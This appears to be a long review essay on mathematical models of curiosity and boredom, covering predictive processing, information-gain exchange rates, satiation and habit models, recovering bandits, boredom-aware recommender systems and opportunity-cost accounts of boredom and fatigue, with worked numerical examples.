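Calling p* a prediction doesn't explain where it comes from. In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply to Sun and Firestone that people need optimistic predictions to act. The body predicts adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and this drives the search for food. Some of these predictions are innate, while others come from habit or from parents and peers. Each has a degree of confidence, and a hunger striker temporarily has more confidence in political expectations than in the expectation of being fed. Van de Cruys and colleagues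 add that people prefer surroundings where they expect their prediction errors to fall, an idea close to Schmidhuber's learning progress.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone respond by adding a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily need. Most people would still leave. Explaining this by saying that they optimistically predict seeing friends and going on hikes assumes that they want friends and hikes. An ascetic would be optimistic in predicting a day alone. Sun and Firestone conclude that the theory still relies on the desires it was supposed to replace.

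They also point out that people try to prevent some of the things they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash. If predictions worked like desires, expecting to drink too much would make this person drink more.

As a general theory of motivation, then, predictive processing depends on p* for most of its explanatory power. This matters less for the formula itself, because one can treat p* as an ordinary utility function expressed as probabilities and ask whether adding information gain to it is a good idea.

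### Does the information term need its own justification?

Seth, Millidge and colleagues defend the information term in *Curious Inferences* (2020). Leaving the room increases prediction error for a while, but what the agent learns outside lets it predict better later. They conclude that an agent that minimises free energy over a long period has to be curious, and that the information term follows from the mathematics and doesn't need to be added.

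Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, three of the four people who wrote that reply, had already questioned this step in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020). They start from the free energy that an agent minimises when it interprets its current observation. This quantity is an upper bound on surprise and has two parts. One falls as the agent's beliefs account better for the observation. The other is information gain, which increases the free energy. This makes sense for interpretation, because an agent should not change its beliefs more than the evidence requires.

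The most direct extension of this quantity to future observations still counts information gain as a cost. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy equals this direct extension minus the expected information gain. The term that makes the agent curious is therefore included "by construction" and does not follow from minimising free energy in the future. With exact inference, the direct extension gives the values in the cost columns of the weather table, so the agent in the middle row would stay in the dark.

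They propose a different objective, the divergence of the future the agent predicts from the future it wants. This objective includes the same information term and has a clearer rationale, but it also favours states in which observations are hard to predict. Suppose an agent has no preference among the pictures a screen could show. Expected free energy is then the same for a blank screen and for television snow, since the agent learns nothing from either. The alternative objective favours the snow, as does the 2013 formula of Schwartenbeck and colleagues, which adds the entropy of outcomes to their expected utility.

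Millidge and colleagues suspect that optimally balancing information against other goals requires an agent to model how learning now helps it over many later steps. Such an agent would value useful information without an extra term for it, as Good's theorem implies. Adding an information term would express a preference for knowledge itself or correct for planning that does not look far enough ahead.

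The appeal to the long run also has to specify a period. Sun and Firestone ask whether people minimise their errors over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. They mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, and people who replay a favourite song. In neither case would the experience do much to improve later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, and describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses.

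### Finding one rule among 81

The information term may be useful even if it lacks a derivation. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) tested it in a simulated game with three coloured balls. The agent sees one ball at a time, may choose a colour at each move, and learns whether the choice was correct. If the centre ball is red, the correct choice is the left ball's colour. If it is blue, the correct choice is the right ball's colour, and if it is green, the correct choice is green. The agent starts with 81 candidate rules of this kind and does not know which is true.

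The agent's expected free energy includes information gain about the colours of the balls in front of it, the probability of each kind of feedback in each situation, and which of the 81 rules is right. Friston and colleagues call the second kind information about parameters and the third information about models. The agent commits to a rule when the odds in favour of that rule reach about nine million to one.

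Over 64 games, an agent with all three terms took an average of 19.4 trials to settle on a rule. An agent without the terms for parameters and models took 28.5, and was faster in only a handful of games. The average score, correct answers minus wrong ones, was 150 with all three terms and 89 without those two. An agent with no information terms scored 51 and failed to find the rule within 64 trials in about half the games. Despite the stringent threshold, the agent with all three terms once committed to a wrong rule, after six trials.

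The experiment is good evidence that looking for the most informative observations speeds up learning. The slower agent was also curious, since it sought to learn the colours of the balls, so the difference between 28.5 and 19.4 comes from what each agent was curious about. But the game does not test how to weigh information against reward. Until the agent settled on a rule, it had no preference between correct and wrong answers, so it did not have to give up any preferred outcome to learn. Afterwards it preferred a correct answer to a wrong one by 8 natural units, or about 11.5 bits of information.

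The researchers switched the agent from learning to scoring by changing its preferences. They also suggest manually ending its interest in the rule by multiplying its record of past evidence by a large number, such as 512, so that it acts as if it had nothing more to learn. In one trial where the agent knew the rule, it found the answer and kept choosing the correct colour while looking at the remaining ball. That ball's colour could not affect its score, but looking carried no penalty.

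### An exchange rate that adapts

With a fixed exchange rate, a designer has to guess in advance how much learning a task requires. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, make the rate explicit and let it change. Their agent chooses the measurement or experiment with the highest value of

β × expected information gain − expected regret

Regret is how far an outcome falls short of what the agent wants, and β is the amount of regret it will accept for one unit of information. If p* falls exponentially with regret, expected free energy has the same form, and the sharpness of the preferences determines β.

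Li and colleagues calculate β in two steps. The agent first looks at the available options and works out a typical ratio of regret to information. It then multiplies this by the share of its original uncertainty that remains. Suppose a typical option has an expected regret of 6 and provides half a bit, a ratio of 12 per bit. When half of the uncertainty remains, β is 6, and when a tenth remains, β is 1.2. (The full version also has an adjustable multiplier and upper and lower limits.)

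The experiments compared constant and adaptive exchange rates (β) on three simulated monitoring tasks. In the first, the agent takes measurements to locate a source, such as a chemical leak, and then sends out a response team. In the second, mistakes near certain places do more harm. In the third, the agent must choose which suspected sources to repair on a limited budget. The best constant values of β were 0.1, 0 and 5 respectively, so no single constant rate suited all three. The adaptive rate came within 5% of the best result in 44% of the settings tested, compared with 20% for constant rates. A constant rate still did best on the repair task, where the agent had to keep investigating sources that seemed unlikely but could do a lot of damage.

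In these tasks, the formula replaced regret with the expected improvement in the final decision from one more measurement. This is already the one-step value of information, so a best β of 0 means that the agent needed no curiosity beyond what the decision required. A positive β probably helped in some tasks because some measurements become useful only in combination with later ones. In the first task, for example, the agent initially favoured the wrong area, and its extra interest in information kept it from settling there too soon.

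The nearest thing to boredom here is the fall in β as the agent resolves its uncertainty. The agent loses interest in learning and turns to whatever action has the least regret, which it may repeat forever. The schedule sets β from moment to moment, but the designer still decides what counts as regret, which uncertainty matters and how strongly β responds to it.

### Letting the larger value win

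Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, do not add the two goals together. In their proposal, curiosity and reward compete for control of behaviour, and the agent pursues whichever is worth more. They also give boredom a symbol, η. In the version that they simulate, the agent compares its latest reward R with the latest value of what it learned, E:

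seek reward if R ≥ E − η; otherwise seek information

Suppose R is 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the last observation had an information value of 0.8, the agent keeps exploring, because 0.8 − 0.1 is more than 0.5. When the information value drops to 0.4, the agent switches to seeking reward. A larger η makes it stop exploring sooner.

Competition and addition can lead to different choices. Imagine choosing between an old favourite restaurant (7 points of enjoyment, nothing to learn), a new one with good reviews (5 points, 1 bit) and a very unusual one (1 point, 2 bits). Leaving out η, the choices are:

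| Value of one bit | Choice by adding | Choice by competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Old favourite | Old favourite |
| 3 points | Good reviews | Old favourite |
| 5 points | Very unusual | Very unusual |

The competing agent never picks the restaurant with good reviews, whatever value it places on each bit of information, because that restaurant is neither the most enjoyable nor the most informative. Most people would consider that restaurant a sensible choice.

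Peterson and Verstynen compared their rule with other exploration strategies on several bandit problems. It matched or beat them, mostly by small margins. Its advantage was largest when the best option's payoffs fell over the first 20 trials before recovering. On that problem, the other strategies did little better than chance, while the curious agent kept exploring. The rule also collected markedly more reward than the others across 1,000 random settings of the strategies' parameters, so it depends less on careful tuning.

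They also prove that their rule is optimal for an agent that counts the larger of the two values at each step, which is a different goal from collecting the most reward. They acknowledge that they have replaced an intractable problem with a related one that they can solve.

The comparison between R and E also depends on their units. An agent that has just earned half a dollar and learned 0.8 bits will explore if it counts its earnings in dollars, but stop exploring if it counts them in cents. Peterson and Verstynen conjecture that reward and information are equally important for survival, but this does not determine how many cents equal a bit, so the choice of units still sets an exchange rate between the two.

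They say that they cannot yet derive the best value of η, and predict that animals adjust it to their circumstances. In their model, boredom only ends exploration and sends the agent back to reward. A program at the best dispenser, with nothing left to learn, would be as bored as the theory allows and would still stay there. The model therefore leaves out the opposite case, in which a person gets tired of collecting points and starts to explore.

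### Questions that open other questions

So far, the value of learning something has come from the uncertainty that it removes. But an answer can also make someone aware of things that they hadn't thought to ask. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, includes this in the value of a question:

V = ψI − λC + τL − φO

I is the immediate value of reducing uncertainty, C is the cost of finding the answer, and L is the long-run return from the new questions the answer opens. O is the value of leaving the question open, as when someone does not want to know the result of a genetic test. The Greek letters are the weights a person gives to each term. In the simplest version, L rises in proportion to the number of new questions.

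Suppose all the weights are 1, each new question adds 1 to L, and there is no reason to leave any question open. A trivia question with I = 4 and C = 1 that opens no others has a value of 3. A research question with I = 2 and C = 4 that opens six others has a value of 4. If the weight on L, the long-run term, falls to one half, the research question's value drops to 1, below that of the trivia question.

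Monosov proposes that the weights change with experience. Someone who gets used to quick, easy answers may come to care more about immediate resolution and effort, and less about the long run. But easy answers could also free up time for harder questions, so the effect depends on the person's surroundings. The weights drift according to what a person has recently asked and what other people are asking, without anyone setting them. The framework is conceptual and Monosov presents no data for it, but suggests testing it by controlling which questions people pursue for a while and then recording what they choose to ask over the following days.

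It has no term for boredom either. Boredom would most naturally be a state in which no available question is worth more than asking nothing. New questions can postpone this state. An ideal information-seeker with finite prior entropy has a limited amount to learn from the start, whereas a person may find more to be curious about as they learn. Monosov describes an earlier model by Murayama in which a learner picks up linked facts in random order. The number of open questions rises until the learner knows half the facts, then declines. Counting the pairs of one known and one unknown fact shows why. With 100 facts, there are 900 such pairs when the learner knows 10, 2,500 at 50, and 900 at 90.

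Simply counting new questions also has a weakness. An agent reading a long list of random digits can ask after each one what the next will be, and the simplest version of the formula weights that question the same as one that opens up a new field.

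## Boredom as falling value from repetition

Every formula so far explains why an agent leaves an activity by what it could still learn, there or elsewhere. But someone can know a film by heart, enjoy it, and still not want to see it again the next evening. A model can represent this without including uncertainty, by making the utility of an experience depend on how much of the same thing the agent has had recently.

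### A stock that grows and decays

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, represent satiation by a stock s for each kind of experience. In each period the agent consumes an amount x, which may be zero. This adds to the stock, and a fixed share r of the total carries over:

next s = r × (s + x)

The experience is worth what it adds on top of the existing stock:

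value = u(s + x) − u(s)

Here u is a function with diminishing returns, such as the square root. Suppose one viewing of a film counts as x = 1 and half the stock carries over to the next evening. Someone watches the film three evenings in a row, takes four evenings off, then watches it again.

| Evening | Stock beforehand | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
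| 8 | 0.055 | 0.79 |

The viewer knows exactly what will happen in the film every time, and the calculation uses no probabilities. If she never took an evening off, the stock would approach 1 and the value would settle at 0.41. The value recovers slowly towards the end. By the eighth evening only about 6% of the stock is left, but the film is still worth a fifth less than it was at first, because the square root is steep near zero.

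One argument for taking a difference of utilities is that two slices of cake eaten a few seconds apart should be worth about as much as the same two slices eaten at once. For such a short gap, r is close to 1, and the square root gives a total of about √2, or 1.41, in both cases. A model that ignores the first slice when valuing the second gives 2 for any gap, however short. When the gap is long, r is close to 0, and *Satiation in Discounted Utility* notes that the model then coincides with the standard one, in which past consumption makes no difference.

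With the square root, watching a film is never worse than doing nothing, so the viewer stops only if she has something better to do. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of stock but subtracts a multiple of it from a fixed base value. If the base is 1 and the multiple is 1.2, four viewings in a row are worth 1, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.05, so by the fourth evening the viewer would rather do nothing. This is closer to the unpleasantness of boredom, although the model represents it only as a negative number.

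### Variety without inconsistency

In the satiation model, a person can choose a film over a walk on Monday and the walk over the same film on Tuesday without having inconsistent preferences, because the model treats seeing a film for the first time and seeing it again the next day as different options. The model adds up the values over all evenings to give each possible history a single number, so the person ranks whole histories consistently and picks the best one available. Baucells and Sarin therefore describe variety-seeking as consistent with rational choice.

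The model makes predictions that could fail, unlike a utility function tailored to one person's behaviour. In the example, a double bill three evenings ago and a single showing two evenings ago both leave a stock of 0.25, so the film should be worth 0.62 tonight in either case. More generally, *Everything in Moderation* characterises the model by a set of axioms, which are conditions on a person's choices. It also shows how to work out someone's initial stock and rate of decay from their preferred rates of consumption. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models*, by He, Dyer and Butler, does something similar for a broader family of models that includes habits.

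Habits matter because repetition can also make people want more of the same. Baucells and Sarin model this with a reference level that moves towards recent consumption. Only consumption above the reference level counts as a gain, and falling below it is a loss. In one of their examples, a consumer picks one of three equally good options in each period, and 20% of the satiation stock carries over. The best plan depends on how fast the reference level adapts:

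| Share of the gap that the reference level closes each period | Best plan |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | Rotate among all three |
| 5% | Alternate between two and never start the third |
| 10% or more | Choose the same one every time |

A person who has knitted the same pattern for decades may be doing as well by her own preferences as someone who takes up a new craft every year. Baucells and Sarin find cases where the best plan starts with frequent switching and ends with a permanent choice. They suggest this is why older people tend to settle into a few established activities.

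People with consistent preferences can still act on them poorly. Someone buying ten ski passes in December may not foresee how tired of skiing she will be by February. In an example from Baucells and Sarin, a shopper divides a budget of 100 units in advance between a good that satiates and one that does not. The best plan spends about 25 units on the good that satiates and yields a total utility of 18.2. A shopper who ignores future satiation splits the budget equally, expects a utility of 22.4 and gets 17.0.

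### Options that recover

Once value can recover, it may be best to skip an option even when it is the best one available. Suppose the alternative to the film is a walk always worth 0.6. Someone who picks the better of the two each evening soon ends up watching the film every third evening, when it is worth 0.69, for an average of 0.630 an evening. If she watched it every fifth evening instead, the film would be worth 0.84 and her average would be 0.647. The first strategy does worse because she returns to the film as soon as it is slightly better than the walk, before it has recovered further.

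Baucells and Sarin have a ten-period example in which the loss is larger. Option A is better than B, but it satiates and is slightly habit-forming. A consumer who looks at one period at a time always chooses A, for a total value of 3.91. The best plan alternates for the first seven periods and then stays with A, for a total of 4.16. In the second period it uses B, worth 0.29, instead of A, worth 0.42, because this raises A's value in the third period from 0.39 to 0.54. Of the 1,024 plans, always choosing A ranks 88th. Simple alternation with A at the end ranks fourth, so a rule of thumb such as tennis on Wednesdays and golf on Saturdays can provide most of the benefit.

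Boredom from repetition can be modeled as a bandit problem in which payoffs depend on the agent's own past choices. The Gittins index does not solve such problems, because it assumes that an option stays the same while the agent is using another. In *Recovering Bandits* (Pike-Burke and Grünewälder, 2019), an option's average payoff is an unknown function of the time since the agent last chose it. *Offline Planning and Online Learning under Recovering Rewards* (2021) assumes that this function never falls as the break gets longer, and also considers options that recover fully after a finite break. Both models leave out how often the agent chose the option before the break, so a film has the same value tonight whether the agent watched it once, yesterday evening, or on each of the last ten evenings.

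Liu and colleagues model satiation as a stock that decays over time. They prove that if all options have the same base value, sensitivity to satiation and rate of decay, the best policy is to rotate through them in a fixed order. An agent that picks the option with the highest immediate value at each step does this without knowing any of the three numbers. If the options differ, the agent has to plan ahead, and the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

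An agent that does not know how quickly each option's value falls and rebounds must also learn these rates. Liu and colleagues' algorithm first estimates them by choosing each option repeatedly, which for a song means playing it until the listener tires of it. It then plans using the estimates.

### Boredom in recommender systems

Companies that recommend films or music have a practical interest in this problem. In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning*, Warlop, Lazaric and Mary (2018) combine how recently and how often a system has recommended a genre into one number, the genre's recency. A recommendation made τ steps ago adds 1/τ to this number, and recommendations older than some limit, such as ten steps, don't count. A genre recommended in each of the last two steps but not before has a recency of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and one recommended only five steps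 ago has a recency of 0.2. They model a user's rating of the genre as a polynomial in its recency.

In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, average ratings for comedy, action and thrillers fell steadily as recency rose. Ratings for drama first rose and then fell, as if people acquired a taste for it before tiring of it. A fifth-degree polynomial accounted for 81% to 91% of the variation in each genre. This only suggests boredom, because the data record when people submitted their ratings, not when they watched the films. Someone who rated her favourite thrillers first would produce the same decline without being bored.

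Their algorithm, LinUCRL, estimates the polynomial for each genre from the ratings it receives and adds a bonus for uncertainty, much as UCB1 does. It then plans the sequence of genres with the highest average rating under these optimistic estimates, and replans whenever its data on some genre has doubled. Warlop and colleagues could not test it on the historical records, because its recommendations would soon differ from those the users had received. Instead, they built simulated users from two datasets.

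| Policy | Average film rating | Ad clicks, relative to always showing version A |
|---|---|---|
| Best at each step, with the user's responses known | 3.536 | +61.3% |
| LinUCRL, which has to learn the responses | 3.540 | +75.8% |
| Best long-run plan, with the responses known | 3.555 | +95.2% |

The film ratings come from a simulation with ten genres, and the clicks come from a simulation based on a company's test of two advertising systems, A and B. Always showing B gave 46% more clicks than always showing A. Planning ahead made a large difference for the advertisements, where LinUCRL did well even though the simulated users did not follow its polynomial model. For films, planning ahead gave ratings only 0.02 points higher than an informed short-sighted policy did.

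In *Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zvi and Kaminka (2026) object that the number of histories to plan over grows too fast. With a memory of five steps, there are 100,000 histories for 10 genres, but about 76 billion for the roughly 150 activities that ElliQ, the home robot for older people they work on, can suggest. If the user accepts a suggestion, ElliQ can make another, and the session ends at the first refusal.

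They replace the gradual curve with a threshold. A user always refuses an activity that the robot suggested too recently, and otherwise accepts it with a fixed probability. The algorithm finds the threshold for each user and activity by a kind of binary search. If the user keeps refusing an activity after a break of seven sessions, the algorithm tries longer breaks, and if she often accepts, it tries shorter ones. Once it has found the threshold, it stops suggesting the activity too early and uses an ordinary bandit algorithm to estimate how much the user likes it.

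In simulations with 117 user profiles and 42 activities, sessions averaged 4.58 accepted suggestions when the algorithm learned the minimum breaks, compared with 2.49 for Thompson sampling without them. But most of the simulated users had randomly drawn thresholds of the kind the algorithm is designed to find. Finding these thresholds took 562 sessions on average, or more than nine months at two sessions a day.

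Zvi and Kaminka also describe a trial with 34 real users that used minimum breaks set by the company. A bandit algorithm raised the acceptance rate from 61% after two weeks to 68.9% after eight, while the company's usual rules achieved 64.7%. They take this as a sign of how much boredom matters. However, the company's usual system seems to have applied minimum breaks too. If so, the improvement came from learning what each person liked.

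### Devaluation through learning

Repetition can also lower value because the agent comes to expect what it gets. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (Yu, Chang and Kanai, 2019) presents an algorithm based on this idea and calls the loss of value "devaluation", a term from experiments in which animals stop working for a food after eating their fill of it.

The agent has two models of what will happen next. Its forward model, P(next state | state, action), predicts the result of a particular action. Its meta-model, Q(next state | state), predicts the next state without being told the action, and so represents what the agent expects given how it usually behaves. Yu and colleagues compare the two to a game of catch. The thrower knows where it is aiming, while the catcher has to guess from the thrower's habits. At each step:

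1. The agent acts, stores the result, and uses its stored experience to improve the forward model.
2. It calculates the divergence of the forward model's prediction from the meta-model's. This is how much the choice of action reveals about the result that the agent did not already expect.
3. It adjusts the meta-model to reduce this divergence. Yu and colleagues identify boredom with this step, because the result becomes less informative to the agent.
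4. It receives a reward equal to the fall in the divergence, which they call devaluation progress.
5. It estimates how much of this reward will follow from each state, and changes its policy to get more of it.

Suppose an agent has four buttons that each light a different lamp, and it already knows which button lights which lamp. At first it presses them equally often, so the meta-model gives each lamp a probability of 1/4. Then it starts pressing only the first button.

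| Meta-model's probability for the first lamp | Divergence (bits) | Reward for the latest change (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | – |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The reward shrinks as the first lamp becomes routine, while the other lamps become unexpected. If they share the remaining 5% of the probability equally, pressing one of their buttons has a divergence of 5.9 bits, so the agent can gain much more by changing its habits. Television snow offers no such reward to an agent that models it correctly, because no action affects the picture and both models make the same prediction.

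This reward differs from information gain because the agent knew from the start what every button does and learns only how it tends to behave. The reward also differs from Schmidhuber's compression progress, which covers everything the agent has observed.

### Curiosity without boredom

Yu and colleagues argue that an agent needs devaluation because curiosity alone would make it repeat itself. An agent might value each outcome by how uncertain its forward model is about it, and never lower that value as the outcome becomes familiar. If one outcome is worth 2 bits and another 1.5, this agent pursues the first forever, like the surprise-seeker that stays at a random dispenser.

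Yu and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for the divergence itself would end up always choosing a single action, even if outcomes are made to lose value, because the meta-model and the policy would adjust to each other in a self-reinforcing cycle. They argue that rewarding the fall in divergence avoids this, because the agent can make no further progress on an outcome it fully expects.

The researchers compared their agent with several others in a simulated square with one region that pulled the agent in and several that pushed it away. The simulation had no noise and no external reward. Each agent moved around for 30,000 steps, then spent another 30,000 training its forward model on the data it had collected. They measured how well the model predicted a set of movements sampled evenly from the whole square, and averaged the results over 128 runs.

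| Agent | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Model trained on evenly sampled data, with no exploration | 0.84% |
| Devaluation progress (the full algorithm) | 1.24% |
| Learning progress of the forward model, with no meta-model | 1.29% |
| Rewards drawn at random from the full agent's record for the same time step | 1.30% |
| Random rewards with a fixed distribution | 1.63% |
| Random movement | 22.15% |

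The agent that moved at random did badly because it got stuck in the region that pulled it in. The full algorithm did best of the exploring agents, and its advantage over the next two is too consistent to be chance. But the advantage is only about 0.05 percentage points, and the agent without a meta-model explored just as much of the square without getting stuck.

That agent could also get bored in Schmidhuber's sense, because its reward was improvement in its predictions. Yu and colleagues did not run the agents they expect to get stuck, so that part of the argument is untested. The experiment also does not show that the reward has to depend on what the agent has just done, because an agent whose rewards had the right size for that stage of exploration, but no connection to its latest action, did almost as well as the one rewarded for learning.

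### The break test

A person who has stopped enjoying something may be satiated or may have nothing left to learn from it. A break can often show which is true. In the film example, the value rises from 0.46 to 0.79 after four evenings off and approaches 1 after a longer break. A switch the agent has already tried offers no information the next day, and none a year later if the agent still remembers what the switch does and nobody can have changed it. Similarly, people enjoy a favourite curry again after a few months without it, but an adult finds noughts and crosses just as dull after a ten-year break.

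A break can restore what there is to learn in two ways. The agent may forget, as when someone enjoys a detective novel again because she no longer remembers who did it. The world may also change, and even the possibility of change is enough if the agent takes it into account. Suppose a switch lights either a red lamp or a green one, and each day there is a 1% chance that somebody swaps the wires. The day after trying the switch, the agent expects to gain 0.08 bits of information by trying it again. If it waits 30 days instead, it expects to gain 0.77 bits, although it has forgotten nothing.

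An experimenter therefore has to check memory and rule out change. If a viewer can still recite the plot, knows that the film is the same, and enjoys it more than she did a month ago, then satiation is the better explanation. (She might still notice something new, so it would help to ask her what she noticed.)

What the person does during the break also matters. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, says that satiation depends on the variety of what people have consumed, as well as the amount and the time since. Two weeks of other curries may therefore restore the appetite for a favourite curry less than two weeks of pasta would. A model with a separate stock for every dish would not capture this difference.

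If Yu and colleagues' agent spent a break pressing other buttons, its meta-model would come to predict the other lamps, and the first lamp would become rewarding again even though the agent had never forgotten which button lights it. If the agent were switched off for the same time, nothing would change. A satiation stock decays in both cases, so comparing a busy break with an idle one would distinguish the two models.

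## Boredom as the cost of staying with a task

Someone filling envelopes may get more bored when she remembers that her friends are at the beach, because the memory changes her view of what she is giving up by carrying on. A satiation stock cannot represent this increase in boredom, because it depends only on what she has done, and she has not filled any more envelopes.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance*, built a theory of mental effort on this idea. In their theory, the mental abilities that people use to plan, hold things in mind and control their attention can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using them on one task means giving up the next-best use. The mind keeps comparing the two uses, and people feel the result as effort or boredom, which leads them to put less into the current task. An older theory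 held that hard thinking uses up a physical resource, usually said to be glucose. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, object that vision accounts for some of the brain's largest demands for glucose, so the older theory wrongly implies that recognising faces should be more tiring than long multiplication.

In this theory, the opportunity cost also grows the longer a person stays with a task. *Inattention over time-on-task* explains that the value of persisting generally falls while the value of the alternatives rises. But this leaves open which alternatives count and why they should become more valuable while nobody is attending to them. Agrawal and colleagues developed a formal model to answer both questions.

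### Expected reward plus the value of information

The model gives every available task a worth:

worth = Q + value of information

Q is the total discounted reward that the agent expects from the task, given what it knows now. The second term is what the agent could learn from the task that would improve its later choices. An agent is bored when its current task is worth less than some alternative. Agrawal and colleagues treat boredom as a matter of degree, which rises when the current task loses worth or an alternative gains it. One can write this as a difference:

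push to leave = worth of the best alternative − worth of the current task

The value of information is the product of two factors:

value of information = Gain × Need

Gain is how much an observation would improve the agent's choice in a given situation, averaged over what the agent might observe. For each possible observation, the improvement is the change in the probability of choosing each action, multiplied by that action's value under the new beliefs and summed over all actions. Gain is zero if the observation could not change the choice. Need is how often the agent expects to face that choice again, with later occasions counting for less.

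For the unknown option that gives 0.9 or 0.1, compared with the safe option that gives 0.8, Gain is 0.05, the average improvement per later round. With 99 later rounds and no discounting, Need is 99.

Both very easy and very hard tasks can have low worth. A person can learn nothing more from a mastered task and nothing from a screen of noise, so Gain is zero for both. A task that is far too hard also has a low Q, because the person will probably fail at it. An easy task has another drawback, which is that it leaves part of the mind free. Someone who could read a novel while doing the job gives up the novel by doing only the job. Agrawal and colleagues cite a survey in which many workers dealt with boredom by doing something else while they worked.

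### Fatigue as the value of thinking

Mental fatigue also makes people stop working, but they usually want to rest and then return to the same task. Agrawal and colleagues explain fatigue as the value of thinking over what one already knows, as a chess player does when working out a move.

Their example of such thinking comes from the hippocampus, a part of the brain that represents places. When a rodent rests, cells there fire in sequences that trace out routes through its surroundings, which neuroscientists call replay. In the model, each replay improves the agent's estimate of how good some action is. The benefit is again Gain × Need, with Gain now measuring how much the thought improves a choice. While the agent is thinking, however, it has to wait for its reward:

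net value of a thought = γ^τ × Gain × Need − (1 − γ^τ) × V

Here V is the discounted reward the agent expects from acting at once, γ is the discount factor, and τ is the duration of a thought relative to an action. If V is 5 and γ is 0.9, a thought that takes as long as an action is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds 0.56. Agrawal and colleagues estimate τ at about 0.04 from the speeds at which rodents run and replay their routes, which lowers the threshold to just over 0.02. They identify fatigue with a positive net value of thinking.

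In one simulation, an agent had to find its way through a maze to a reward. It replayed no experience on the first trial, because it did not yet know of any reward. It replayed a great deal over the next several trials, then stopped once its estimates were good enough to act on without more replay. A smaller maze required less replay. The model therefore predicts that fatigue is greatest when a person has partly learned a difficult task. Boredom should be strongest in tasks that are mastered or that offer nothing to learn, and the remedy is to explore something else.

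Boredom and fatigue are harder to separate in people. Agrawal and colleagues mention an experiment in which a task meant to be boring raised people's ratings of fatigue more than a task meant to be demanding did. They suggest that the rating scale may explain the result, or that bored people may tire because they let their minds wander.

The two quantities can also combine, because an agent may need to think in order to plan its exploration. In another simulation, the agent walked down a corridor and chose between two ends, one with a reward of 5 and the other with a reward of 1. The rewards were shuffled at random every five trials. The value of checking an end that the agent had not visited for N trials was

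5 × (1 − e^(−kN))

where k is how quickly the agent expects things to change. After five trials away, a check is worth 1.1 if k is 0.05 and 4.6 if k is 0.5. The agent earned the most with the moderate value of k. This is some support for treating restlessness as useful in the right amount, at least in a world whose changes the designer knows about. The agent kept stopping to think for as long as the simulation ran, and Agrawal and colleagues say that they don't know whether to call this state boredom or fatigue. They suggest that it might correspond to mind-wandering.

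### An alternative that drifts

The main example of growing boredom has two options. One always gives a reward of 1. The other's reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability at every step, whether or not the agent is using that option. If the agent starts with the fixed option and stays there, it still expects a reward of 0 from the drifting option, but becomes less and less sure of that estimate.

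After two steps, the drifting option is at 2 with probability 1/4, and otherwise at 0 or −2. If the agent looks and finds it at 2, it can switch and collect 1 more at each step. Otherwise it goes back to the fixed option, so Gain is 0.25 a step. After four steps there are 16 equally likely paths. One ends at 4, which is 3 better than the fixed option, and four end at 2, which is 1 better, so Gain is (3 + 4)/16 = 0.4375.

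To look, the agent must take the drifting option once, which loses it 1 on average. In the table, the agent looks once, then picks the better option and keeps it for good, with no discounting. Because the drifting option is as likely to rise as to fall, the expected advantage the agent finds by looking stays the same at every later step.

| Steps since the agent knew the value | Chance that the drifting option now pays more than 1 | Gain per later step | Later steps needed for a look to pay |
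|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | – |
| 2 | 25% | 0.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.44 | 3 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.85 | 2 |
| 20 | 41% | 1.35 | 1 |

The fixed option's reward and value stay the same, and the agent knows the option as well as ever. The push to leave grows only because the agent's knowledge of the alternative is going out of date. This explains why an alternative should become more valuable while a person is busy with something else, a question Kurzban and colleagues left open.

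Each check of the drifting option also restarts the wait before another check is worthwhile. An agent that finds the option at −2 has no reason to try it again for at least four steps, since it could not reach 2 any sooner. People who check the news during dull work seem to follow a similar cycle, although when news becomes interesting does not usually depend on when they last checked.

Need also affects how long the agent should wait before it looks. If γ is 0.5, all the later steps together count as much as one undiscounted step, and the agent should wait 14 steps. If γ is 0.9, they count as much as nine, and it should wait only two. A more patient agent therefore gets bored sooner, because it cares more about the future and so has more use for what it finds, although people who are easily bored are reputed to be impatient.

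Agrawal and colleagues mention UCB1's bonus for neglected options as an approximation to the value of information. The growth here, unlike that bonus, is justified by how the world behaves.

### How far the model goes

This explanation of growing boredom works only if the world can change or the agent has options it has not yet learned about. The program on the best dispenser in an unchanging grid would never get bored. Similarly, someone who knows a film by heart, and knows exactly how pleasant a walk would be, has no information to gain from either. If the film is worth more to her than the walk on Monday, it is worth more on Friday too, unless the model includes satiation.

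The value of information in the model is also partly short-sighted, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. It counts every later use of what the agent learns from one observation, but leaves out what the agent could go on to learn afterwards. In the drifting example, the drifting option stands at 1 or −1 after one step, so a look cannot reveal anything better than the fixed option, and the calculated value of looking is zero. But an agent that finds the option at 1 could stay with it, gain if it rises, and leave if it falls to −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, this makes the look worth about 3.5 points, even if the agent never tries the option again after leaving. The simple formula would therefore keep the agent at the fixed option for too long, while an agent that planned further ahead would be restless from the start.

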